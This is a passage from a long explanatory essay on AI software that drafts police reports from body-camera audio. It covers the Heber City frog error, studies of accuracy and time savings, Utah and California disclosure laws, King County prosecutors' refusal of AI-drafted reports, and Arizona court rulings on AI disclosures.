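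There is a good case for this view. The error reportedly came up during a free trial, when a department should want to find it, and nobody has identified anyone it hurt. Officers are supposed to correct drafts before they sign them, and if this officer did, the process worked. One absurd sentence is also weak evidence of whether the drafts are worse, on average, than what a tired officer types at the end of a shift.

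Joe Patrice of Above the Law argued that the story was cause for concern. The frog is funny, he wrote, because anyone can tell it is false, but nobody can tell whether a line like "Suspect appeared nervous and evasive" is false. He compared police reports with the fake citations that AI has put into lawyers' court filings. Lawyers mostly get caught because an opposing lawyer and a judge have reason to look up the cases. Fewer people are both able and motivated to check a police report.

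Carscoops raised the subtler problem that an officer may leave in a description that slightly overstates what happened because it seems close enough. A report of a traffic stop can later affect a driver's insurance, license or job application. SmarterArticles described the frog as a warning sign rather than the harm itself.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The first group is right that the frog sentence probably did no damage, while the second is worried about errors that an officer might not spot. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) offers better evidence for that worry than anything from Heber City. It describes research in which errors remained even after officers had reviewed the drafts.

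VICE made the most practical suggestion, that the department check its earlier reports for other mistakes. Even if the drafts were gone, the department could have compared the signed reports with the recordings, but none of the coverage mentions that it did. Defense attorneys may also have a reason to look. Neatorama cites a lawyer, Steve Lehto, who thinks they could exploit errors like this one.

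### What Heber City did next

The department still wanted to use AI after the frog report. Officials had told FOX 13 in December that they would keep using it and only had to choose a system. By May 2026, report-writing software was in regular use, and Sever told KPCW, the local public radio station, that a report that used to take an hour now took about ten minutes. He also thought the reports were better than the ones his officers had been writing, because officers often have to stop typing to respond to an urgent call. KPCW disclosed that Heber City helps fund the station.

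KPCW's story doesn't name the product, and the evidence is mixed. In December the department was leaning toward Code Four, but by May officers were also using live translation, which they start by double-tapping their body cameras. Axon sells a service like this together with Draft One, and Post Independent's *Glenwood Springs approves Axon public safety technology contract* describes a Colorado city buying both in one package. This only weakly suggests that Heber City chose Draft One, because it could have bought translation from one company and report writing from another. Buying Draft One would have required the city council's approval, so if the department chose it, the council's minutes should contain a vote.

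There is no good evidence of new safeguards either. SmarterArticles says the department "simply added more review", and Particle.news mentions "added oversight", but neither explains what changed. The only check in KPCW's story is that officers review the reports, which they were already supposed to do when the frog appeared in one. Sever said that investigations, interviews and complex events still need a professional translator, but KPCW reported no similar limit on which cases the software could write up.

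## Errors and studies published in 2026

The first independent test of the accuracy of AI-drafted police reports came out while Heber City was choosing its software. Ian Adams, who led the Manchester trial, and several colleagues had police supervisors rate finished reports without knowing which ones officers had written with AI. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports less accurate. In spring 2026, the ACLU publicized the study as further evidence that the software's benefits "may be illusory".

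### How supervisors rated the reports

The study used 80 reports from a randomized trial, probably Manchester's. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of them and written the other 60 themselves. The 92 reviewers were sergeants or higher from departments across the country, and on average they had spent almost 22 years approving reports. They produced 354 ratings, so each reviewer read about four reports. The ACLU lists five measures (clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and utility), but the study's abstract refers to six.

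The two groups didn't differ reliably in overall quality. All six estimates favored the reports that officers wrote alone, and the gap in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.038). If the software made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Adams told the ACLU that the effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th, a drop of a little over a third of a standard deviation.

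That is a moderate effect, but the p-value overstates the evidence for it. If there were no real differences on six independent measures, the chance of at least one p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold would be 1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%. All six measures pointed the same way, which would happen by chance only 2 × (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or 3%, of the time if they were independent. But a reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several measures at once. The study also included only 20 AI-assisted reports. The ACLU concluded that experienced managers see the software as a step backwards in both accuracy and usefulness, but for usefulness the only support is the direction of the estimate.

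The supervisors hadn't been at the scenes, so the study measured what Adams calls perceived accuracy. They may have rated clumsy but correct reports too low and smooth reports containing a false sentence too high.

The reviewers did no better than chance at guessing which reports had involved AI. They would have approved about 22% of the reports in each group, which matches earlier estimates of how often real supervisors accept a report the first time. The identical rates count against the idea that Draft One saved Manchester time because supervisors sent fewer reports back, although nobody had to rewrite a report because of the reviewers' decisions.

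A computer analysis of the text found that the AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read, but the supervisors' ratings didn't reflect this. Sever, the Heber City chief, had argued that a second reader would catch a bad report. The supervisors did rate the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect when the software can't see, but they approved them as often as the other reports.

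Axon's own blind comparison, *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024), was more favorable. Experts rated the Draft One reports significantly higher on terminology and coherence. The reports also averaged slightly higher on completeness, neutrality and objectivity, but the sample was too small to show that those differences were real. Draft One also used fewer "very active" words, such as "run", about suspects. Axon thinks this may be fairer to them, but that depends on whether the less active words accurately describe what they did.

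The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Axon didn't ask its experts about accuracy. Its tests for racial bias also didn't cover the speech recognition. They checked 382 narratives against their transcripts, in one case changing only the word for the suspect's race.

### Does it save time anywhere?

Adams told the ACLU that "there is not a single independent evaluation" supporting what the companies tell police departments. Besides the Manchester trial, he cited three studies of other tools. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found that a tool used by British police added 18.5 minutes per incident. Becker and colleagues found in 2025 that experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI coding tools. Rotenstein and colleagues found in 2026 that AI scribes saved doctors about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments but didn't reduce their work after hours.

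Two of these are weak evidence about police reports, because AI coding tools have improved a great deal since early 2025 and programming is a different job. The scribes are a closer comparison, and they saved 13 minutes in eight hours. That is under 3%, while Axon's chief executive has talked about freeing 20 to 25% of an officer's day.

The British study, *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025), is the most relevant. It examined a tool called ADA in Hertfordshire, north of London, where officers interview some victims of domestic abuse by video call. ADA transcribes the interview and takes two or three minutes to draft a witness statement, along with a risk assessment and a summary for the next officer. The officer checks the statement and agrees on the final version with the witness, who signs it.

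ADA's statements had few spelling or grammar errors, but they described the context and the sequence of events poorly. They also left out small details and contained small errors, some of them hallucinated. A British witness statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words, but ADA's statements used an academic style and words that witnesses don't normally use. A statement should even keep the swear words when it quotes an offender, but most transcription tools remove them automatically.

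Walley and Glasspoole-Bird concluded that extra checking had offset some of the gains in productivity, a milder finding than the 18.5 minutes Adams cites. They also found that ADA helped people who had difficulty writing statements, while experienced officers wrote better ones without it. An average across a whole police force could hide that benefit. They had evaluated only the first version of ADA and expected the second to do better. By August 2026, though, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) listed Hertfordshire as having stopped using a tool that transcribed calls and drafted reports, apparently ADA.

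Hertfordshire's process had one safeguard that Draft One lacks. The person recorded knew what she had said and read the draft before it became final. A resident quoted in an American police report normally can't review the draft.

Some of the benefit may be less effort rather than less time. Matthew Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who worked on the trial there, told Proof News that the software leaves officers with "a lot less thinking to do", which he believes feels like saving time. In the same article, Adams suspected that the 82% saving in Axon's advertising was "flimsy" because it rested on officers' own estimates. But in RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast funded by the Justice Department's COPS Office, he called the tools "really good, really useful" and limited his claim about time to the current generation.

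### Lafayette and Form One

The most specific complaints of 2026 concern another Axon product, Form One, which fills in the boxes on police forms, such as names and addresses, whereas Draft One writes the narrative. In July, Thomas Brewster of Forbes reported on emails about Form One he obtained from police in Lafayette, Indiana, through a public records request. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes his findings at length.

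After seven months of testing, many Lafayette officers thought Form One was wasting their time. It got names and license plates wrong even when someone had said them clearly on the recording. One officer wrote that a simple form that used to take him 30 seconds now took three minutes because he had to fix so many errors. Another wrote that the tool saved no time and made mistakes.

Axon's spokesperson replied that Lafayette had "early access" to the product, which implies that the finished version will be better. Techdirt points out that neither the company nor the department provided information that would let outsiders check this.

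The emails don't show how often Form One made mistakes, because officers who are annoyed with a product are more likely to write about it. Their estimates of lost time deserve the same caution as the Manchester officers' estimates of saved time. But anyone with the recording can confirm that a plate number is wrong.

Techdirt argues that if Axon's software can't copy a name into the right box, there is little reason to trust it to describe a whole police stop. This is partly fair, since both products have to get names from recorded speech. But license plates are unusually hard to transcribe, because the surrounding words don't help speech recognition guess the next character, and one wrong character makes the whole entry wrong. Plates are also easy to check, because an officer can compare the form with the vehicle's registration. For a false sentence in a narrative, the only comparable record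 is the body-camera footage.

Brewster also reports that officers in Manchester spent a lot of time correcting Draft One's text. They had to fix inaccuracies, add missing facts and remove irrelevant information. "It was just easier to type the report themselves," Barter told him. Film dialogue is an extreme case of irrelevant information, and Barter's account suggests that officers there were already deleting milder examples in 2024.

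### A threat that the woman denied

In October 2026, Australia's ABC News described a much more serious error. According to Fradella and White, police were testing Draft One on a past case. The draft included a claim that a person carrying a concealed gun had earlier threatened a woman's life. An officer who reviewed the body-camera footage found that the woman had told police there were "no threats or anything like that".

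This error closely resembles the false death threat in the invented example of the resident and the cartoon, but it didn't come from a television. The woman denied that there were threats, and the draft turned her denial into an accusation. Speech recognition may have missed the word "no", which is short and easy to miss, or the transcript may have been correct and the language model may have misinterpreted it. If the word was missing from the transcript, Axon couldn't restore it by turning down the model's creativity.

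An earlier threat to kill, in a case with a hidden gun, could affect the charge, the plea offer and whether a judge releases the suspect before trial. The claim that an officer turned into a frog would not lead anyone to charge a person with a crime. The threat is also plausible in such a report. The police caught the error because they were testing the software and had a reason to compare the draft with the recording.

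An officer who reviewed the draft within a few hours of the call might have caught the error too, because he would presumably still remember the answer to such an important question. A link from the sentence to the recording would also have worked better here than with film dialogue, because he would have heard the woman contradict the draft.

One error in one test doesn't show how often Draft One reverses what people say. But any department could run the same kind of test at little cost before buying the software, because it already has recordings and signed reports from closed cases. Using closed cases also puts no suspect at risk.

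### What a false draft does to memory

The defense that the officer would remember what happened assumes that reading the draft doesn't change his memory. Stanley argued in 2024 that it could. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues tested the idea with AI-generated police reports in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026).

In one study, 432 people received an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report of the same incident, which was either accurate or contained false information, then took memory tests and gave their impressions of the incident. Those who read the false version remembered the incident significantly less well, and it also changed their view of what had happened. The effects were strongest in people who identified strongly with the police.

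The researchers also tried two safeguards, having some participants look for errors in the report and others watch body-camera footage. The journal abstract calls these safeguards "largely effective". The same team's poster for a conference that May, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), calls the protection "partial". The two descriptions are compatible, and both suggest that careful review is worth the time.

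The participants had only read about the incident, while an officer has lived through it and usually sees the draft within minutes, so his memory should be harder to distort. But false information most affected the participants who identified with the police, as most officers presumably do.

Even an accurate draft may leave an officer with a weaker memory of the incident. Adams, a former officer, said in the RTI International podcast that people remember a report they wrote better than one they only reviewed. Friends still call him about incidents he attended but can't recall because he never wrote about them. Fradella and White report that a pilot in Warren, Michigan, required officers to write as little as 10% of a narrative themselves.

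Adams, who likes the technology, doesn't think banning the tools is realistic. He suggests that officers start with their own outline, rough notes or spoken account, let the software put it into good English, and then edit every sentence. Stanley, a critic of the technology, has made a similar proposal for dictation. It is unknown whether this approach would save time.

### Checking events against the footage

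None of these studies checked police reports against recordings event by event. Mustafa and Husain (2026) argue in *From Weapons to Events* that nobody has done this for police footage. Earlier research on the tools looked at whether officers used them and how much time they saved, but did not check whether each reported event was on the recording or whether each line of speech was attributed to the right person.

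They built a test of their own from 27 publicly released British police videos, 118 minutes in all. The software had to transcribe the speech, label each speaker as an officer, a member of the public or someone else, and list events from a set of 16 types, such as handcuffing. An event counted as correct if its type was right and its timing overlapped enough with the human-corrected version:

overlap = time in both intervals / time in either interval ≥ 0.3

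If an officer handcuffed someone from 1:00 to 1:20 and the software placed the handcuffing from 1:10 to 1:30, the two intervals would share 10 of the 30 seconds they cover together, an overlap of 0.33, which is just enough to pass.

The best of the four systems combined several models, including GPT-5, and used both picture and sound. It scored 63.1 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both missed events and wrong ones. In a separate check, 13.6% of the events it reported had no support in the recording. The system also attributed 27.7% of the lines of speech to the wrong kind of speaker. All four systems did worse on long recordings and noisy audio.

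These numbers don't apply directly to Draft One or Code Four. No police force has used the experimental system, the videos over-represent dramatic incidents, and news outlets had edited many of them. Two other AI models drafted the list of reference events, which people then corrected, so the list may contain errors. Still, the results make it less likely that video alone will solve the problem, because a system with access to the picture got the speaker wrong in more than a quarter of cases, even though it had only three kinds of speaker to choose from.

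### The errors that officers miss

The number of false statements that remain in AI-drafted reports after officers sign them is the most important figure, and it is still missing. If a draft contains *d* errors on average and officers miss a share *m* of them, an average of *d* × *m* errors remain in each report. For example, if there is one error for every two drafts and officers miss a fifth of the errors, 1,000 errors would remain in 10,000 reports. Nobody has published *d* or *m* for real police reports.

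As software improves, *d* falls, but officers who rarely find a mistake may look less carefully, which would raise *m*. In the search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rare, but they still missed fewer in total, 3 per 1,000 pictures instead of 35. Better software should therefore leave fewer errors overall, though the improvement should be smaller than the software's accuracy alone would suggest.

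Short trials probably underestimate *m*. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Fairfax County, Virginia, said in the RTI International podcast that people watch a new tool's output closely and then get comfortable with it. Most of the trials so far lasted two or three months. *RCMP quietly testing AI-drafted reports from body camera audio* (Nardi, 2026) describes a pilot of Draft One that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police began in July 2025 and planned to run for a year in ten detachments in British Columbia and Alberta, with a budget of up to $200,000. A year is long enough to compare how carefully officers edit in the first and last months, if someone keeps the drafts.

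Adams collected supervisors' ratings of reports that officers had already edited and submitted. These ratings are the closest anyone has come to measuring the errors that remain after editing, but they are opinions about how accurate the text looked. In 2025, EFF asked how often officers were finding and correcting the software's errors. Axon offers a way to keep the original drafts, so a department can now find out by comparing them with the recordings and its signed reports.

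To estimate an error rate of around 5% to within two percentage points, a department would have to check roughly 460 randomly chosen reports. In a London trial that Mustafa and Husain cite, officers made 48,281 recordings totaling 12,212 hours, an average of 15 minutes each. At one recording per report, playing 460 of them would take about 115 hours, or three weeks of one person's time. The department would need to do the same for reports that officers wrote without AI, because those also contain an unknown number of mistakes.

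## Laws, prosecutors and courts from 2024 to November 2026

On September 25, 2024, five months after Axon announced Draft One, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told local police that they would not accept any police report narrative written with the help of AI. No one had yet measured how often the AI drafts were wrong. Legislators in Utah and California allowed the drafts but required police to disclose them. In November 2026, news broke that an Arizona court commissioner had released a suspect after reading a disclosure that the police report was drafted with AI.

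### King County's refusal

Daniel J. Clark, a chief deputy prosecutor, sent the instruction to the county's police chiefs and sheriffs after several agencies asked about Draft One and ChatGPT. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, obtained his memo through a public records request. Clark wrote that he understood how long reports take and how short-staffed some departments were, and that his office did not fear new technology.

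He objected to public chatbots mainly because of privacy. Federal rules restrict where police can send criminal justice information, and a chatbot company may keep what an officer types. Draft One complied with those rules, so his objection to it was about errors. He complained that it kept no drafts and did not track its error rate or how many mistakes officers fixed.

Clark's example was an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. He expected busy officers to overlook errors like that and certify the report under penalty of perjury. An officer who defended the report on the witness stand would be proven wrong, and if the officer blamed the software, there would be no draft to confirm it.

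The *Brady* rule also covers evidence that undermines an officer's credibility, so prosecutors may have to disclose a single false report in every later trial where the officer testifies. Clark wrote that without a draft, officers could not establish that their mistake was "an error of oversight, and not falsehood." He presented the ban largely as protection for the police.

An officer who types his own report can also mistakenly say an absent colleague was there, and no draft would prove that the mistake was honest either. But the software adds mistakes that the officer didn't make, and he still has to answer for them. Clark gave only one example and no error rate, though his argument doesn't depend on a high rate.

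The ban was still in place in April 2025, according to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025). It covers only criminal cases. Seattle's police watchdog looked into a sergeant who had used ChatGPT and Grammarly for internal reports and concluded that the prosecutors' instruction didn't apply, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*. In June 2025, Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025) noted that nobody knew how other prosecutors were responding. The prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, was less strict and told police in September 2026 to "be cautious", Jones reported.

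A ban like King County's is hard to enforce unless police say when they have used AI. The experienced supervisors in Adams's study couldn't pick out the AI-assisted reports, and there is no reason to think prosecutors would do better.

### Utah's disclosure law

Utah began requiring disclosure on May 7, 2025, when S.B. 180 took effect. Its sponsor, Democratic state senator Stephanie Pitcher, knew that several Utah agencies used Draft One, and she wanted minimum standards for it, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah lawmaker wants police to disclose when they use artificial intelligence* (2025).

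The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to any police report or other law enforcement record "created wholly or partially by using generative artificial intelligence". The report must contain a disclaimer that it includes AI-generated content, and its author must certify that they have read it and reviewed it for accuracy. Each agency must have a policy that sets out which AI tools employees may use and for what, and includes a warning that violations may lead to discipline.

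S.B. 180 covered Heber City's trial, which began about six months after the law took effect. Any finished report that an officer drafted with Draft One or Code Four needed the disclaimer and the certification. If the frog sentence stayed in a signed report, an officer certified that he had reviewed that report for accuracy. If he deleted the sentence before signing, the review served its purpose, and nobody had to keep a record of the deleted sentence, because the law doesn't mention drafts.

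The West Jordan report is less certain, because police there were already using AI before the law took effect.

S.B. 180 leaves the method of review to each department, so Heber City could turn off the errors Draft One deliberately inserts and still comply. The text doesn't specify how a court should treat a report that lacks the disclaimer, and the only penalty in it is discipline by the agency's own head.

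### California keeps the first draft

California's governor signed S.B. 524 on October 10, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. Ferguson counted it as the second state law of its kind. The law, whose text appears in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 524*, goes considerably further than Utah's.

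| | Utah, S.B. 180 | California, S.B. 524 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A disclaimer that the report contains AI-generated content | A fixed sentence, plus the name of every AI program used |
| What the officer signs | That he read and reviewed the report for accuracy | That he reviewed the report and its facts are true and correct |
| First draft | No rule | The agency keeps it for as long as the official report |
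| Audit log | No rule | Must identify who used the AI and any recordings used |
| Software covered | Any generative AI | Software that drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation |

An officer who read the draft carelessly and missed the claim about the frog could still honestly sign Utah's certification, which states only that he reviewed the draft. In California he would be signing something false, because an officer's signature there vouches for the facts.

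Utah's law is broader than California's in one respect. An officer who types notes into ChatGPT and pastes the result into a report has clearly used generative AI, but California's definition refers to camera recordings and dictated reports and may not cover typed notes. California's definition does cover dictation, which Stanley prefers to Draft One.

California's law requires an agency to keep the "first draft", which it defines as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". If an officer generates three drafts and works from the third, the law doesn't clearly require the agency to keep the one he used.

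The California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, told legislators that prosecutors rely almost entirely on police reports when they file charges, and that Draft One already offered everything the bill required. The second claim was wrong about the bill's requirements for drafts. EFF, which supported the bill, pointed out in July 2025 that Draft One could not then comply with them.

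At a hearing in May 2025, a witness told legislators about an error in an AI-written medical note, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025). A patient with HIV had mentioned pine needles in the yard, and the note described the patient as an intravenous drug user.

The main police union group opposed the bill because courts and defense lawyers might treat a labeled report as less reliable, even if an officer had used AI only to correct grammar. A court in Arizona later gave some support to this objection. The group also worried that the definition would cover spell-checkers, but this objection was weak because the definition already specified software that drafts or enhances a whole narrative.

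The legislature loosened the audit requirement. The committee's July version required the log to identify anyone who changed a report. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 524* (2025) summarizes the final version, which requires the log to identify only the recordings and the person who used the AI. A lawyer can still compare the first draft with the signed report to see what changed, but may not be able to tell whether the officer or his supervisor made the changes. The Assembly passed the bill 50 to 17.

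### Utah's failed second bill

Pitcher returned in January 2026, while the frog story was still spreading, with a bill about the settings that departments switch off. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), known as S.B. 205, would have made each agency list the safeguards available in its software and publish whether it required each one, didn't use it or let employees turn it off. The bill named deliberately inserted errors, a minimum amount of human editing, disclosure, and limits on the types of crime the software could be used for.

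Under that bill, Heber City's residents could have looked up whether their police had turned on seeded errors, but the department could have left that feature off. The bill also provided that a violation would not keep evidence out of court, so defense lawyers would have had little to gain from proving one.

The state senate passed S.B. 205 by 28 votes to 0 in late February. According to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), the House struck the bill's enacting clause on March 6. A bill has no legal force without that clause, so S.B. 205 didn't become law.

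### If an officer had signed the frog sentence

Suppose an officer had signed the invented report about the resident and her neighbor, and prosecutors had charged the neighbor with threatening to kill the resident. The report contains two lines from the cartoon, one about the frog and one about the threat. The neighbor's lawyer would care about the frog mainly because it would help her challenge the report's account of the threat.

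She could ask the officer whether he had turned into a frog and whether he had read the report before certifying it. Either he had read it and missed an absurd sentence, or his certification was false. She could then ask whether a television was on, whether he had replayed the recording, and whether he remembered the resident mentioning a threat or had only read about it in the draft.

#### Sworn statements

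The officer probably wouldn't be guilty of perjury for overlooking the claim about the frog, because American perjury laws generally punish only people who knowingly lie under oath about something that matters to the case.

A false sworn statement can also invalidate a warrant without being perjury. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the US Supreme Court let defendants challenge the sworn statement behind a search warrant if the officer included a falsehood knowingly or "with reckless disregard for the truth". The judge removes the false part and decides whether the rest would still justify the warrant. Removing the claim about the frog would not affect that decision, but removing the threat may leave too little to justify the warrant.

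*Franks* doesn't cover negligence, so it matters whether an officer who signs a draft without reading it is reckless or merely negligent, which is a difficult question. A sentence about a frog in the signed version would be excellent evidence that he hadn't read it, and could help a lawyer get a hearing on a harmful false statement in the same document.

#### Disclosure to the defense

The lawyer would be in a worse position if the officer had deleted the frog but left the threat, because the signed report would then look normal. She could discover that dialogue from a television had got into the narrative only by seeing the first draft or watching the footage closely enough to notice.

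In California the police would still have that draft, which is why EFF considered the retention rule significant. But the law doesn't require the agency to send the draft to the defense. The lawyer could request it and argue that *Brady* requires prosecutors to disclose it because it casts doubt on the threat. According to Ferguson, courts have also yet to decide whether the defense is entitled to the audit logs.

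California's law also provides that a draft "shall not constitute an officer's statement". This presumably stops a lawyer from presenting a deleted sentence about the frog as the officer's earlier account, which is fair because the officer never adopted it. The provision doesn't make the draft secret or prevent the lawyer from using it to show how the software made its mistake.

The audit log would prove less. A log that meets California's minimum would show that the officer used AI on this recording, but not whether he or the AI wrote about the frog. Draft One's log might be more useful, because it also records when the officer requested the draft and when he signed the statement. Most adults need about two and a half minutes to read 600 words, so if the officer signed a draft of that length 40 seconds after it appeared, he can't have read it properly.

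#### If the draft is gone

If nobody kept the draft, the officer could say that the software wrote the frog sentence. Most people would believe him, because the film would be on the recording and no officer has a motive to make that up.

The case of Clark's absent officer is harder to resolve. If nobody on the recording mentions the absent colleague, the name could have come from the software or from the officer who filed the report, and the recording wouldn't show which. Police could run the recording through the product again, but the company may have updated the model since, and even the same model can produce different text. So a new draft without the name wouldn't prove that the original draft lacked it.

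The defense probably couldn't get the case dismissed just because the draft had disappeared. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the loss of potentially useful evidence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. Some state courts hold the police to a stricter standard. A lawyer could cite the Axon manager's remark about avoiding "disclosure headaches", but that describes the company's motive rather than the officer's. Prosecutors would reply that the best evidence, the recording, still exists.

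#### Refreshed memory

At trial, an officer normally has to testify from memory, but he may look at his report to refresh it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 612, which many states follow in some form, the other side may then be able to inspect the report and question him about it. If he refreshed his memory with an AI draft, the defense has another argument for seeing that draft.

If the report doesn't revive the officer's memory, prosecutors may try to have it read aloud as a "recorded recollection". The federal rule requires that the witness once knew about the matter, that he made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh in his mind, and that the record accurately reflects what he knew. An officer can adopt words that software wrote. But he couldn't have known that the resident reported a threat, because she hadn't, and the Oklahoma City sergeant didn't remember hearing the color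 of the suspects' car. A signature can make it look as if the officer once remembered such details when he didn't.

All these arguments need a hearing or a trial, and most defendants plead guilty before either.

### The Arizona release

An Arizona state trooper arrested a 37-year-old man on Interstate 10 in Phoenix shortly after midnight on October 29, 2026. According to the arrest report, the man was driving at about 100 miles an hour and his breath smelled of alcohol. The trooper also reported finding several open containers in the car and seeing all six signs of intoxication he looked for in roadside tests.

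The report ended with a disclosure that the trooper had written it "with assistance from Truleo AI", a rival of Draft One. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel of the Maricopa County Superior Court released the man at his first court hearing. The Phoenix station ABC15 reported the release on November 12 (Hatchett, 2026, *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*).

Fenzel had to decide whether there was probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the man had committed a crime. He said the court was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the factual allegations, in whole or in part, and so could not determine probable cause "at this time". *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) gives more of his statement, in which he listed the officer's observations and signature among the things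 AI might have produced.

The judge didn't dismiss the case, and ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) reports that he left prosecutors free to pursue it. He also didn't find that the report contained an error or that courts must reject AI-drafted reports, and a ruling at this level doesn't bind other judges. Henderson says the suspect then failed to appear in court on November 12, and calls that his trial date. It was more likely the arraignment that ABC News mentions, since a drunk-driving trial two weeks after an arrest would be extremely quick.

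Fenzel's reasoning can be challenged. Probable cause is a low standard, and judges routinely find it based on secondhand information. The trooper had put his name to specific observations, and if he had adopted the words as his own, it is hard to see why it should matter who chose them.

A judge at a first hearing often has only the officer's written account and can't watch an hour of footage. The disclosure didn't help much, because it also said that all facts were "based solely on the officer's account", while the California Assembly committee describes Truleo, like Draft One, as working from body-camera audio. Fenzel had no way to know whether the trooper had dictated his observations, in which case the statement could have been accurate, or the software had drafted the report from a recording, which would have made it wrong or at least misleading.

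A microphone can't smell alcohol, so either the trooper said or typed that detail or the software made it up. Drunk-driving reports are full of stock phrases about breath and open containers, and a language model could easily add one that nobody had said. There is no evidence that this happened in Phoenix, but the disclosure didn't rule it out. Ferguson had anticipated this problem. He used the term "generative suspicion" for AI text that takes the place of verified evidence in a statement of probable cause, as Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* explains.

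The release gave some support to the California police union's prediction that a disclosure would count against officers, although a court commissioner, rather than a defense lawyer, raised the doubt. It also gave departments an incentive to say nothing where no law requires disclosure, since they could then avoid Fenzel's question. Utah and California do require it, but Utah's minimum disclaimer would have given Fenzel even less information than Truleo's did.

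### The county attorney's warning

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which prosecutes felonies in the Phoenix area, had already emailed police about AI disclosures. ABC15 obtained the email and reported it on November 24 in Grigg (2026), *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. According to The Phoenix Focal, a small local site, Tom Van Dorn, the office's liaison to the police, sent the email on November 10 (*Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance*, 2026). He admitted that prosecutors didn't yet know exactly what judges wanted, but he offered a template.

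In the template, the officer declares that he used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid", for grammar, organization, formatting and clarity. He also states that all the facts came from his own investigation, that AI did not determine probable cause, and that he remains fully responsible for the report.

That may be true of an officer who typed his own account and asked software to tidy it, but it would be a poor description of Draft One, which does much more. If Draft One had put the cartoon's threat into a report, an officer who signed this template would be adding a second false statement. The wording is also the same for every report, so a judge can't learn from it how much the software contributed to a particular one.

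Fenzel raised the same point in another case. Police in Gilbert, a Phoenix suburb, arrested a woman on November 12 after relatives said she had held a knife in front of someone's face during a family dispute. The officer disclosed that he had used Draft One for the report and had reviewed and edited it.

The Phoenix Focal describes this as a second case in which Fenzel declined to find probable cause. He rejected the felony assault charge because there was too little information about whether the alleged victim reasonably feared immediate injury, not because of AI. According to the narrative, there were no specific threats and the woman hadn't moved toward the alleged victim. Fenzel found probable cause for the two misdemeanors, disorderly conduct and criminal damage, but said the weight of the evidence was "limited" because he had little information about how much AI had contributed to the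 narrative. The county attorney's office sent the charges to Gilbert's prosecutor for review.

The site also presents the email as a response to both rulings, but Van Dorn sent it two days before the Gilbert arrest, so it could have followed only the drunk-driving case.

The Gilbert ruling is the more workable of the two. Fenzel gave the report less weight because the officer had used AI, but still found enough in it to support two charges. To give it more weight, he would need to know which product the officer used, whether it worked from a recording or from the officer's own account, and what the officer changed. Attaching the first draft to the report would provide most of that information.

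### Is the signing officer responsible?

Police and software companies consistently answer these concerns by saying that the officer who signs the report is responsible for it. Axon told GeekWire in 2024 that narratives "continue to be the responsibility of officers" and that an officer must edit, review and approve every one. Raul Garcia, a lawyer for Arizona's state police, told ABC News that "the trooper remains the author of the report" and is responsible for its accuracy.

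This is sensible as a rule about accountability, and both Utah and California build on it by requiring a signature. Without the rule, an officer could blame any false statement on a machine that nobody can cross-examine. Courts also treat other documents that people sign but didn't write this way.

It works less well as a guarantee that the report is true. An officer can accept full responsibility for reporting the cartoon's threat, and the neighbor can still face a charge based on it. Any punishment for the officer comes after someone has found the mistake.

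The rule also puts the risk on the officer, who has the least control over the software. The company chooses the model and its instructions, and the department chooses the settings, but the officer may end up with a credibility problem that prosecutors must disclose for the rest of his career. Clark refused the drafts partly because he took the officer's responsibility seriously.

Garcia said that Arizona state troopers must complete training and check each draft against the body-camera footage and other evidence, verifying times, names, locations and actions, before a supervisor reviews it. A trooper who did this would probably notice errors such as an officer turning into a frog, an invented threat or a colleague listed as present who wasn't there. But the disclosure that Fenzel read didn't indicate whether the trooper had compared the draft with the footage.
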